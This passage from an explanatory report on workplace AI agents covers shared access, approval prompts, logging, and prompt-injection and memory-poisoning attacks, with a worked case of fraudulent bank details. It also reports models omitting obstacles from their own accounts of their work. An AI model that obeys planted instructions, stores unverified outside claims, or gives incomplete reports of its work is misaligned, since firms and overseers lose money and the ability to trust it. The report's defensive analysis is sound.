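- An agent that requires both kinds of permission can reach **B ∩ P**, the things that are in both sets.
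- Claude Tag with personal connectors can reach **B ∪ P**, the things that are in either set, though it needs the asker's consent for the personal part.

These sets determine what the agent can read. Whether it can safely post an answer depends on who will read the channel. If a channel has n members with permissions P₁ to Pₙ, the set that every member may see is

V = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

An answer is safe to post if everything it reveals is in V.

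Suppose #billing has 40 members, including the six who may query the warehouse. The other 34 may not, so the warehouse isn't in V. If each member asks one warehouse question and everybody reads every reply, each answer reaches 34 people who couldn't have looked it up themselves.

| What the agent can reach | Questions answered | Views by people without warehouse access |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| B, with the warehouse in B | 40 | 40 × 34 = 1,360 |
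| P | 6 | 6 × 34 = 204 |
| B ∩ P, with the warehouse in B | 6 | 204 |
| B ∪ P, with the warehouse in B | 40 | 1,360 |
| B ∪ P, with the warehouse not in B | 6 | 204 |
| B, with the warehouse not in B | 0 | 0 |

Checking the asker's permissions removes 85% of the views in this example. The other 204 remain because the asker was allowed to ask, but some of the people who saw the answer were not allowed to see it.

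If the conversation moves to a private channel with only the six, the warehouse is in V and any of them can ask about it. In a one-to-one message, the asker is the only reader, so V equals P and an agent acting as the user can't show them anything they couldn't open themselves.

The firm can also keep B inside V, so that Claude can reach only what all 40 members may see. Anthropic suggests something close to this, advising administrators to scope a channel's access to its "least-privileged member". That works if permissions are nested, with each senior person able to see everything a junior one can, but in many firms they aren't. Suppose a programmer may read the code but not the invoices, and a bookkeeper may do the reverse. A channel with both of them should reach neither the code nor the invoices, which is less access than either person has.

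The calculation treats anyone who can't query the warehouse as not allowed to know what is in it, which is often too strict. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* describes a marketer who has never had warehouse access, joins a channel for a product launch, asks Claude how many enterprise customers signed up last week and gets the answer. Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing this kind of access, presents this as a failure, but many firms would happily tell a marketer that number. They may restrict the warehouse because it also holds customers' bank details, or because a careless query can slow it down for everyone. The marketer could also ask Claude for source code and any keys left in it, and that access is much harder to defend.

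A smaller B is therefore often a good choice for the firm. It could create a warehouse account that can read only summary tables with no customer names, and give that account to #billing. All 40 members would get useful figures, and the six would do detailed work elsewhere. Someone has to build and maintain those tables, which is probably why firms are tempted to connect the whole warehouse.

The audience also grows after Claude has answered, because someone who joins #billing next month can read old replies. Since #billing is public, any of the firm's 200 employees can join, so the firm should work out V for all of them. An employee can also have Claude post a summary of the thread in another public channel, and Claude might save a figure as a workspace note that it then reads everywhere.

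Claude Tag does check whether a channel includes guests from outside the firm. It turns off workspace search in those channels because the results could contain messages guests can't see. By default, it doesn't answer there at all. If an administrator chooses a middle setting called "Channel only", Claude answers guests too, using only the access attached directly to that channel. Anthropic doesn't make a similar check for employees with different permissions, presumably because checking every member's rights in every connected tool is much harder than detecting a guest.

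### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in a 1988 paper. In his example, a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in a directory that also held the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The compiler was a confused deputy because it used authority it held for one purpose to act for someone who lacked that authority.

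*7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) applies the term to Claude Tag. Borah works at Akto, which sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in finding risks. In Borah's example, a product manager gets Claude to roll back a software release, which the manager couldn't have done alone. Anthropic doesn't dispute that this is possible. In its June post, it said that a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's access covers it. It called this unusual but necessary for agents that serve a team.

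Whether the agent is a confused deputy depends on what the administrator intended. Hardy's compiler was never meant to let users change the billing file. But an administrator who gives #billing access to the warehouse may intend all 40 members to query it, just as many firms have a bot that lets anyone in a channel release new code. Tenable describes Claude Tag as following the same pattern as these bots.

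The comparison with a release bot is weaker when it comes to what each can do. A release bot has a few fixed commands, so an administrator can think through all of them. Claude can do anything its account allows, in any combination, for anyone who can describe what they want. Few administrators will have considered every query that a warehouse login permits. An outsider could also influence how Claude uses its access by planting text in a document, which makes broad access more dangerous.

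### When joining a channel grants access

Tenable writes that inviting someone to a channel gives them no new permissions, while Borah writes that membership has become an access decision. Both are right in their own terms, because a trainee who joins #billing still can't log in to the warehouse but can now get its contents by asking the agent. Tenable advises firms to manage membership as the access boundary. Anthropic warns that anyone who joins a public channel can use whatever is attached to it, and tells firms to keep powerful logins in private channels.

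Employees may not think of channel membership as a way of getting access. People join channels out of curiosity or to follow a launch, and hardly anyone leaves when the work ends. A channel's access can also depend on its name, because an administrator can attach an access bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as names beginning with "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then change its access by making the name match the pattern or stop matching it.

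Tenable raised some of this with Anthropic on 30 June, a week after the launch. Anthropic replied the same day and clarified how the model works. Two days later, it confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments on product setup to the responsible team. It treated the shared access as intended behaviour.

Firms on the Enterprise plan can limit who may use Claude by role. On the Team plan they can only limit use to people with an account in the firm's Claude organisation. These controls only cover whether someone may ask Claude anything, not which tools it uses for them. They also don't limit who can read its answers, so an employee whose role doesn't let them query the warehouse through Claude in #billing can still read the answers it gives others there.

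### How much access to start with

Anthropic's June post says that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later, because each connected system makes the others more useful. But it also advises starting with baseline access in a few channels, reading the record of what Claude did and extending access one grant at a time. Borah objects to generous initial access and recommends read-only access that expands only when there is evidence of need, which is close to the post's more gradual approach.

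Anthropic's point about combining systems has some merit. To explain why a clinic's payment failed, Claude may need the ticket, the payment record and the latest code change together. But Anthropic bases the claim on its own experience and gives no figures, and its staff presumably already share a lot of internal information. A firm that handles clinics' payments has more to lose from sharing information that widely.

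Cutting back access later is also harder than it sounds. Removing a login may break somebody's routine and draw complaints, and a login that Claude doesn't need can go unnoticed because nobody complains about it. If Claude starts with few logins, it reports what it couldn't reach, so the missing access is visible.

### The planned check on the asker

In the same June post, Anthropic promised an "identity-aware overlay" for firms with complicated permissions. With it, Claude would act only when both the channel's access and the asker's permissions allow the action (B ∩ P). Anthropic also promised just-in-time grants that would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access.

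The overlay doesn't appear to have shipped. Borah reported on 11 August that it was still a plan. In its documentation from early December, Anthropic still lists as one of the benefits of agent identity that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic also explains that Claude can read and summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it, if the channel's connector can.

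The overlay would be harder to build than it looks from the formula. Tenable notes that Claude Tag has no mapping from a Slack user to that person's rights in each connected tool, so the overlay would need one. It would also need a rule for routines, which run without anyone asking. If a routine used the rights of the person who created it, it would again be tied to that person's job. If it used only the channel's rights, a trainee could get around the check by setting up a routine to fetch what Claude had refused to tell them.

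Meanwhile, firms can get part of the effect with personal connectors. The example firm could leave the warehouse out of #billing, and each of the six could connect it to their own Claude account, if the warehouse supports that. Claude would use each connection only for the person who made it, as in the fifth row of the table. The firm would lose any routine that uses the warehouse, such as a Monday post of failed payments, and would have to trust the six to notice when an answer shouldn't go to the whole channel.

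### Do people read approval prompts?

Several of these safeguards rely on a person's approval. OpenAI uses it for write actions and Claude Tag for personal connectors, and just-in-time grants would add more approval requests. How well these safeguards work depends on whether people read what they approve.

Evidence from older kinds of software is mixed on whether people heed permission requests and warnings. In a 2012 study of Android phones by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, which combined a survey with laboratory observation, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found more encouraging results in 2013 when they analysed over 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security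 certificate, but past only a third of Firefox's certificate warnings and fewer than a quarter of Chrome's malware warnings.

Approval requests for an agent's writes are probably more like the Android permissions than the malware warnings, because they interrupt something the person wants done and almost all of them are harmless. If the example firm's agent makes 50 writes each working day and one a month is wrong, the approver sees about a thousand requests for each one that should be refused. Few people would still be reading carefully after that many.

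Claude Tag's prompt has a box to save the choice for future requests. An employee who ticks it and chooses "Allow" won't see the prompt again in any channel, and Claude will post results unless the sensitive-content check catches something. This spares people repeated prompts, but a choice made for one spreadsheet then applies to everything the employee has connected. "Allow with review" is the better choice to save, because the employee still sees each result before Claude posts it.

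Approvers would probably pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer of them. The firm could let its OpenAI agent comment on tickets without approval but still require it for refunds and messages to clinics. It could use action constraints for rules that never vary, such as sending email only to addresses at the firm. Each approval request should show the exact message and its recipient, since "Send email?" gives the approver nothing to check. A manager could occasionally include a draft addressed to the wrong clinic to see whether anyone stops it.

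The approver also needs the authority to approve. Anthropic handles this for guests, whose clicks on an approval button grant nothing, but leaves it to the firm for employees. Suppose a support employee asks the agent for a $1,500 refund, above the $1,000 limit, and the agent asks her to confirm. If she reads the request carefully and clicks "approve", the agent has checked only that she meant what she asked for. Under the firm's rule, the request should have gone to the finance head.

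## Planted instructions and false memories

Much of what a workplace agent reads comes from outsiders, unlike the $1,500 refund request, which carries the name of the support employee who made and confirmed it. In the example firm, clinics write the complaints that staff paste into #support, suppliers email invoices, and anyone can publish a web page that the agent might open while looking into a fault.

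A language model receives all of this as text, together with the employee's request, the channel's instructions and the agent's notes. Developers label where each part came from and train the model to obey some parts and only read others. For example, Pluto Security found that when Claude Tag fetches a channel's history, the system puts a warning before it to treat the messages as data. The warning is also text, so the model has to use judgement to apply it. Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a database runs a command that a visitor typed into a web form. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them for language models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

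In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A complaint might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach a list of the firm's other clinics to the reply. If the agent obeys, that reply discloses the list, but the next thread starts without the complaint.

Memory poisoning lasts longer because the outsider gets a false or harmful entry into the agent's notes. In Claude Tag, a false channel note could mislead everyone in that channel, and a false workspace note could mislead the whole firm. The entry can be an ordinary false statement, such as a wrong deadline or phone number, rather than an instruction, so it may get past a model that has learned to refuse suspicious commands.

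The harm can also come much later than the attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes University of Calgary research on 2,614 simulated attacks against agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually or waited for a particular trigger, and could look normal at every step until their effects appeared in later interactions. A firm that tests its agent only just after it has read a malicious email could therefore miss a mistake the agent will make a month later.

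### From an email to a payment

Suppose the example firm pays a supplier about $9,000 a month to send its text reminders. On 6 October an email arrives that seems to come from the supplier and gives new bank details. An analyst pastes it into #billing with the rest of the week's supplier mail and asks the agent what needs doing. The agent gives a sensible list. Without being asked, it also saves a workspace note saying that the reminder supplier has a new account and giving the number.

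On 3 November someone in a private finance channel asks the agent to prepare the month's supplier payments. The agent reads the workspace notes and fills in the new account. The finance head sees the right supplier, the right amount and the usual date, and approves the payment. Two weeks later the real supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoice.

Criminals were sending false bank details to accounts departments long before agents existed. The agent changes what the person approving the payment sees. If the email had gone straight to the finance head, she might have noticed an odd sender address. By November, the same bank details reach her in a request from the firm's own agent, in its usual layout, with no email attached.

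The agent could have avoided this by ignoring the email, saving the new account as unconfirmed, or noticing that the accounting system still listed the old one.

### An office assistant under attack

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a similar case in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a July study from New Mexico State University. Their agent handled one employee's email and calendar. They fed it five invented working days of emails, meetings and calendar events. An attacker with no access to the employee's account or the agent's memory then sent it a single misleading email or invitation. Later the researchers asked the agent to do something ordinary, such as email a colleague, and checked whether it did what the attacker wanted.

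The researchers ran 16 attack scenarios five times each on five memory systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem, which had also done poorly on GroupMemBench. They tested each system with four fairly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents stored about 98% of the false entries and acted on about 60%. The most resistant system, ExpeL, keeps records of past tasks as examples to learn from, while the others mostly keep facts. Agents using it acted on 28% to 63%, depending on the model.

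Neither average applies directly to a product like Claude Tag. The 98% mostly reflects assistants that save nearly everything they receive. Claude saves selectively, so fewer false entries should get in. But the assistants in the study had to search for the false entry later and sometimes didn't find it. Claude doesn't have to search for its notes, so a false entry that gets in is likely to reach the model every time.

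The study's most useful finding for a firm is that wording can make an attack much harder to detect. The researchers wrote each attack in two versions, one as an order and one as a polite request or a false description. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the other versions. DataFilter, a model trained specifically to detect prompt injection, caught none of either. A standard prompt injection from an existing benchmark failed almost every time against three of the five memory systems, so the agents were resisting obvious commands while accepting subtle falsehoods.

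Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, which checks memories when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. The saving check comes in three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model gives each candidate entry four scores between 0 and 1: its origin *o* (1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email), its reliability *r*, its usefulness *u* and its type *t* (1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information, 0 for a fact). Ordinary code then calculates

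U = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

V = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V, the vulnerability score, is below 0.6.

The supplier's bank details, from an untrusted email, can pass both tests. If the model classifies them as contact information, V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and if it rates them essential but unreliable, U is 0.6. If it classifies them as a fact, V is 0 whoever sent them. An instruction from the same sender would get a V of 0.8, and the code would reject it. The formula therefore mainly filters out instructions, which helps explain why the middle level still let in at least 70% of the politely worded attacks with the GPT and Gemini models.

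The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects anything that seems able to change the agent's behaviour, and a second model looks for signs that the attacker has fooled the first model. This cut the share of attacks stored to 15% on average with three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, still stored 77%. When the researchers added the check on retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with the three stronger models and about 20% with Llama. In the memory system the researchers report in detail, the quality of the agent's answers fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

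These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attackers didn't know about it or adapt to it. The researchers also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Even with better weights, a filter that reads only the message couldn't always tell a fraudulent email from a real one, because a real supplier that changes banks could send exactly the same email.

### How well current models resist

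AI companies measure how well their models resist planted instructions and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July system card for Claude Opus 5. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, 0.2% of single attempts to attack Opus 5 succeeded. The table gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

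| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
| :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark, the best model from another company | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

In 129 further scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI's own tests use different attacks from Anthropic's, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update. Workplace agents mostly face hidden instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time when the instruction was hidden in an email, web page, file or tool result. It failed about 0.05% of the time when a user tried to override the rules directly.

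A success rate of 0.2% is low, but outsiders can send as many emails as they like. If attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.002 and 15 attempts, this gives 3.0%, somewhat more than the 2.0% Anthropic measured, so repeated attempts seem to help an attacker a little less than the formula implies. For 500 attempts it gives 63%, which is probably too high for the same reason, but a firm with a public support address should still plan for an occasional successful attack.

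The system card figures also measure planted instructions. An account number in a plausible email isn't an instruction, so a low rate gives little reassurance about the supplier case.

### Outside tests of Claude Tag

Two security companies tested Claude Tag in the summer of 2026. Both sell protection for AI tools and benefit when firms worry, so Pluto Security's mostly favourable results are more believable. In July, when Claude Tag ran on Opus 4.8, Pluto placed harmless test instructions in Slack messages, bug reports and the documents that accompany code. Claude refused all of them. In one test, Claude was asked to summarise a ticket that contained an instruction to set up a daily routine. It summarised the ticket without creating the routine, and told the person who had asked for the summary to request the routine directly if they wanted it.

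A subtler test used a bug report template that asked for technical details of Claude's sandbox, which might help an attacker. Claude filed the report without those details and flagged the template as an attempt to extract data. It also adopted a formatting habit from a configuration file in the code, but declined to follow an instruction in such a file to post to a channel. Pluto notes that it tried a limited set of attacks and that a model's judgement can vary between runs.

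Planting false facts worked better than planting false instructions. A tester saved an invented fact in one public channel, and Claude later repeated it word for word to someone who had never joined that channel, with a link to the original message. Claude also brought up the fact when answering an open question that didn't mention it. Under the December rules, only a workspace note would spread this way. Because the tester was an employee, the result shows how far a false entry spreads once Claude has saved it, but not that an outsider could plant one by email.

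Tego AI (2026) reported a more worrying result. It had a bot post Slack messages containing Claude's name as plain text rather than a real mention. According to Tego, Claude treated these as requests, retrieved internal information, posted it in Slack and deleted the original. Anthropic disputed that such messages start any work in the default set-up, and Pluto had also found that Claude ignores messages Slack marks as coming from an app. Tego and Pluto may have used different settings.

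If a bot copies customer emails into #support, the example firm can test this by having the bot post a harmless request and seeing whether Claude acts on it.

### Flaws in Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants

Researchers found serious flaws in workplace assistants in 2025 and 2026. The most recent case, ReLeak, became public on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Cato AI Labs showed that an outsider could email an employee and have Copilot send confidential information out of the firm. Copilot only had to process the email during a normal request; the employee didn't need to open it or click anything. The attack worked because Copilot couldn't reliably tell outside content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's protections against this kind of attack failed.

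The information could leave through an image address fetched by Microsoft's search engine Bing, links in documents that Copilot generated, or the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft closed the route through the code environment on 17 September and the other two on 11 and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Largely the same team found a similar flaw in Copilot, called EchoLeak, in 2025, and thinks Microsoft has made too little progress since then.

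Copilot acts with the permissions of the person using it. This avoids the shared-access problems of agent identity, but it didn't help here because the attacker could access whatever the targeted employee could, and a head of finance can access a great deal.

ZombieAgent was a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT, which had recently gained connections to email and other services. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT leak data, and that an attacker could also store an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, where it would persist. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 without explaining how, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix protects memory in general or only blocks the routes Radware reported.

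Attackers can also target approval settings. Until OpenAI fixed a flaw on 8 June 2026, an employee's click on a malicious link could have created a workspace agent with the employee's access and with approval requests switched off, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026).

### Preventing the error and limiting the damage

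The usual defences do different things against an instruction to send data out and against the supplier's false account.

| Defence | Instruction to send data out | False bank details |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The model's own resistance | Prevents most attempts | Does little |
| Recording each note's source | Speeds up the clean-up | Can prevent the payment, if the approver sees the source |
| Keeping outside mail in a separate channel | Limits the damage | Prevents the note from spreading |
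| Reviewing new notes | Comes too late for a single task | Prevents the payment, if the reviewer questions the note in time |
| Narrow access | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Blocked destinations | Limits the damage | Has no effect |
| Taking account numbers only from the accounting system | Has no effect | Prevents the error |

Recording sources takes little effort. The note could read "New account for the reminder supplier, from an outside email on 6 October, not confirmed", with a link to the email. The finance head would then see the clue that the agent's tidy payment request had left out. Chris Latimer, whose company Vectorize sells memory for agents, argues in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026) that after an attack a firm mostly needs to know where a memory came from, but that filtering memories before the agent saves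 them is much better. Vectorize has a commercial interest in that advice, but the AM-Sentry results support it. The firm can add a rule about sources to the channel's instructions, though Anthropic describes such instructions as guidance that the system doesn't enforce.

Separating outside content works only if the firm isolates the channel that receives it. If supplier mail goes into a private channel with no payment tools, any false note based on it stays there. Making only the finance channel private doesn't help, because a false workspace note from #billing would still reach it. Staff also have to keep the mail out of public channels, where Claude could find it by searching.

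A weekly review would give the firm four chances to catch the note between 6 October and 3 November. But "reminder supplier has a new account" looks like something finance has already dealt with. The reviewer needs to see where the note came from, and needs a rule that bars entries such as account numbers, logins and approval limits from notes.

Narrow access reduces the harm from a mistake, whatever its cause. An agent that can only draft payments can't send money, and the firm could cap the amount of each draft. But in the supplier case, the agent only drafted the payment, and a person approved it. A better safeguard is for the accounting system to show "account changed since last payment" on the approval screen. Ordinary code can do this by comparing two account numbers, and instructions in an email can't change how that code works.

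Restricting where an agent can connect, as Claude Tag's proxy does with its list of allowed addresses, protects data but not money, because the payment leaves through the firm's own bank. ReLeak shows that such restrictions can fail even for data. Copilot's code environment was supposed to have no open route to the internet, but the researchers got around that. The other two routes ran through Microsoft's own services. A list of allowed destinations therefore protects a firm only on the routes it covers, which may not include the vendor's own services.

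The only defence in the table that reliably stops the false payment is to take the account number from the accounting system instead of the agent's memory. The finance team changes an account number in that system only after calling the supplier on a phone number it already had. The call shows whether the supplier really changed its account, which nothing in the email can show.

If the firm finds the false note only in late November, someone should keep a copy of the email for the bank and the police. They should then delete the message from #billing and reply in the thread that it was a fraud, so that the agent doesn't save the same account again. The workspace note should direct anyone who needs the supplier's account to the accounting system, without giving a number. The finance head also needs the agent's logs to find every other payment, reply and document the agent prepared while the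 note existed.

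## Logs, tracing and human review

Finding everything that a false note affected is an audit. For each action the agent took, the auditor has to answer five questions:

1. What did the agent do?
2. Who asked for it?
3. Under what authority did it act? In other words, whose login did it use, and which rule allowed the action?
4. What information did it have?
5. Which memory entry, if any, influenced it?

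An audit log records events and who caused them, such as a refund issued by an agent's account at 14:07. A trace records the steps of one run in order, so it can show that the agent looked up a clinic's payments before issuing that refund. For an agent on its Azure cloud service, Microsoft puts the same trace ID on every event that belongs to one request, so an engineer can follow the request from the user's message through the agent's reasoning and tool calls to the reply.

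### The log Anthropic promised

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026, it told administrators that they could view a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. Its help article from that month, *What is Claude Tag?*, describes a page that lists every scheduled and one-time task and all network calls Claude makes under its own identity. But according to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, from July, the page listed only scheduled tasks, and there was no log of each action and who requested it.

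The launch version persisted anyway. Borah wrote in August that Anthropic's log ties each task to a requester, so a firm has to match that log with the connected tool's log. According to Anthropic, the firm had no such log to match.

As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic still says that Claude Tag has no per-action log showing every task and who requested it. The list of places to look for this information has grown since July and now includes session transcripts. Firms on the Enterprise plan can read these transcripts through the Compliance API, a programming interface for auditors and legal teams, and could assemble most of the promised log from them.

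On the Team plan, an auditor starts with the Activity page in the administrator settings. It lists every routine with the person who created it, links to the memory files, and lets an Owner download network events, which are Claude's calls to outside services. In July the download left out traffic to code repositories and over MCP, the protocol that many connectors use. In December Anthropic described the download as best effort. Calls can go through without appearing in it.

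The name attached to each action also helps with tracing. It works best for code, because each pull request links back to the Slack thread it came from. According to Anthropic, when someone in a thread has Claude post in another channel, a line under the message links to the original thread and names whoever last addressed Claude there. If a support employee asks for an announcement and the support lead then asks Claude to shorten it, the line names the support lead.

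For most other actions, the firm depends on the connected tool's log. Borah points out that this log lists Claude, not the employee who made the request. When Claude uses an employee's personal connector, the log lists that employee instead and may not show that an agent was involved. According to Anthropic, only that employee can open the session containing the detailed steps.

### What OpenAI records

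OpenAI's workspace agents have the kind of log that Claude Tag lacks, though only for customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans. As of April 2026, according to OpenAI, the log covers changes to an agent and its triggers, the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, each connector call, and each time the agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. OpenAI writes these events to files that nobody can change. Each file covers about ten minutes, and 99% of events reach a file within 30 minutes.

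If the example firm's agent produces 1,000 events a day, about ten may arrive more than half an hour after they occur. A check that reads each file only once, after half an hour, will miss them. OpenAI delivers each event at least once, so some may arrive twice. The firm can use each event's ID to remove duplicates, which can otherwise make one refund look like two.

Unchangeable files protect the record from tampering, but the record may still lack something the auditor needs. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, publishes a list of the fields it collects from OpenAI's log. They include an ID that links everything in one run, the person or schedule that started it, the name and status of each connector action, and the path of any memory file the agent used. The list has no field for the memory's text, so an auditor could learn that the agent read a file about refunds but not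 what was in it. OpenAI also offers a trace of every run, which may contain more.

### One wrong refund

Suppose the example firm uses Claude Tag on the Team plan. In January its bookkeeper notices that the firm refunded a clinic $900 on 12 November. The clinic had paid its $450 monthly fee twice, so the refund should have been $450. The $900 refund was under the $1,000 limit, so nobody in finance had to approve it.

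The payment system's log shows that Claude's service account issued a $900 refund at 14:07. The entry doesn't identify a Slack thread, and Claude uses the same account in #support and #billing. The bookkeeper searches Slack for the clinic's name and finds a thread that began in #support at 14:02. A support employee had asked Claude to sort out the double charge, and the support lead had added "yes, refund them in full", but neither had specified $900.

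Two months later, it is hard to establish what Claude was authorized to do. The settings show that #support can use the payment login today, but the Activity page doesn't list past changes to access. The bookkeeper can't tell whether an administrator meant #support to have the login or added it for #billing and left it available to other channels.

It is also unclear what information Claude used. It replied in the thread, "Done, I've refunded the double charge in full". The network events for that hour may include its calls to the payment system, but won't necessarily show which charges it looked at.

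The mistake can't be traced beyond the agent's current memory. The notes for #support now include "Double charges: refund only the duplicate". If Claude had that note in November, it didn't follow it. But the note may have read "Double charges: refund in full" until someone corrected it in December, and the old wording could easily have caused the mistake. Owners can open the memory files, but Anthropic doesn't describe any history of earlier versions.

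On the Enterprise plan, the bookkeeper could find out much more. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains people's messages, Claude's replies, and each tool call with its result. It would probably show Claude finding two charges of $450 and requesting a refund of $900. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* describes a separate feed that records when someone adds a login, changes a network rule or gives an agent access to another channel. The bookkeeper could use it to work out what access #support had on 12 November.

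The transcripts have gaps too:

- They leave out Claude's reasoning and any images, such as a screenshot of the clinic's bank statement.
- Long tool inputs and results stop at 10,000 bytes unless the auditor asks for more.
- The field for the person who started a session can be empty.
- If the auditor filters sessions by an employee, the results leave out those that Claude ran under its own identity, which is how it works in channels.
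- Each run of a scheduled task is a separate session, and no field gives the task's name.

Anthropic also doesn't mention the notes Claude reads among the transcript's contents, so the old wording may not be there either.

Someone could also destroy this evidence by deleting #support in Slack. Anthropic then deletes the channel's transcripts, and it says its audit log doesn't record deletions that start in Slack.

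An OpenAI agent would leave a better record of what it was allowed to do. When someone publishes an agent, the log entry includes its connectors, the actions it may take and its approval settings. The log would also record whether an agent had rewritten the refund note in December, but not the note's earlier wording. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, according to Elastic, so by January the bookkeeper would need the firm's own copy.

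Even if the bookkeeper found the old note, that would show only that Claude could have relied on it. To test whether the note influenced Claude, the firm could repeat the request in a test channel, using an account that can't move real money, perhaps ten times with the note and ten times without it. If Claude refunds $900 in eight runs with the note and one run without it, the note is the likely cause. The result is weaker evidence if Anthropic has changed the model since November.

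The easiest problem to fix is that the refund isn't linked to the thread. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a good example, a log in which each entry marks the actor as an AI agent, names the person who initiated the event and, if the event came from an agent session, gives the session's ID. A payment system may have no such fields, but if it lets users add a comment to a refund, the firm can instruct Claude to put the thread's link there. Separate service accounts for #support and #billing would at least show which channel a request came from. To keep a history of the notes, the firm can have Claude post the full list in the channel at each weekly review, which leaves a dated copy in Slack.

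### Why the agent's own report can't replace a log

Asking Claude in January why it refunded $900 would be quicker, but it would base its answer on the thread and its current notes. If those notes included "refund only the duplicate", it might call the refund a mistake, even if an older note had caused it.

Reports that agents write immediately after a task can be incomplete too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a model can behave better and still report less completely. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The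 example firm could give its agent similar instructions but would still need an independent record to check whether they worked.

Suppose the clinic had attached a bank statement that the agent couldn't open. The agent might rely on the clinic's message alone, refund $900 and post "Done". The support employee would have no reason to look further. A log would normally include the failed attempt to open the file, because the software that handles the agent's tool calls writes the entries, whatever the agent posts in the thread.

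A firm can use its logs to check agents' reports. A short program could list every run that had a failed call, along with the agent's final message. A person could then see in a few seconds whether the message mentioned the failure.

A log is also harder for an attacker to influence. They can plant an instruction for the agent to leave something out of its summary, but this won't change the payment system's log unless the agent's login has permission to edit it. Firms should therefore not give the agent's login that permission.

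### How much people can check

Suppose the example firm's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and each takes three minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, more than six people could do in a full working day. The firm could instead have one person check a random 5%, or 50 actions, in two and a half hours.

If ten of the day's actions are bad, each has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the sample includes at least one of them with probability

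1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

On average, the reviewer would see one bad action every two days.

Random sampling is much better at detecting a recurring fault than a single mistake. If a wrong note causes an agent to take ten bad actions a day, a 5% sample has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one of the 50 bad actions in a five-day week. A single wrong refund has only a 5% chance of being sampled, however much it costs.

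The firm can do better by deciding which actions matter most. If 40 of the 1,000 actions move money or send messages to clinics, and the other 960 are routine, such as adding labels to tickets, the reviewer could check all 40 and ten randomly chosen routine actions in the same two and a half hours. The table shows the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of the ten bad actions with this method and with a purely random sample.

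| Where the ten bad actions are | 50 random actions | All 40 risky actions and 10 routine ones |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Spread evenly over all 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Eight among the risky ones, two among the routine ones | 40% | 100% |
| All among the routine ones | 40% | 10% |

In the middle row, the reviewer sees at least eight bad actions under the risk-based plan, compared with an average of half an action under random sampling. The plan works less well if the firm is wrong about which actions are risky. For example, saving a workspace note looks routine, but a false note can redirect a payment a month later. The firm should therefore keep some random checks and move a type of action into the risky group when those checks find a problem with it.

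The type of action is only one sign of risk, so the reviewer should also look at actions for which the log names no requester, actions that followed an email or web page from outside the firm, and actions based on a note less than a week old. If the firm reviews only amounts above its approval limit, nobody will check payments like the $900 refund, which went through without approval because it was under that limit.

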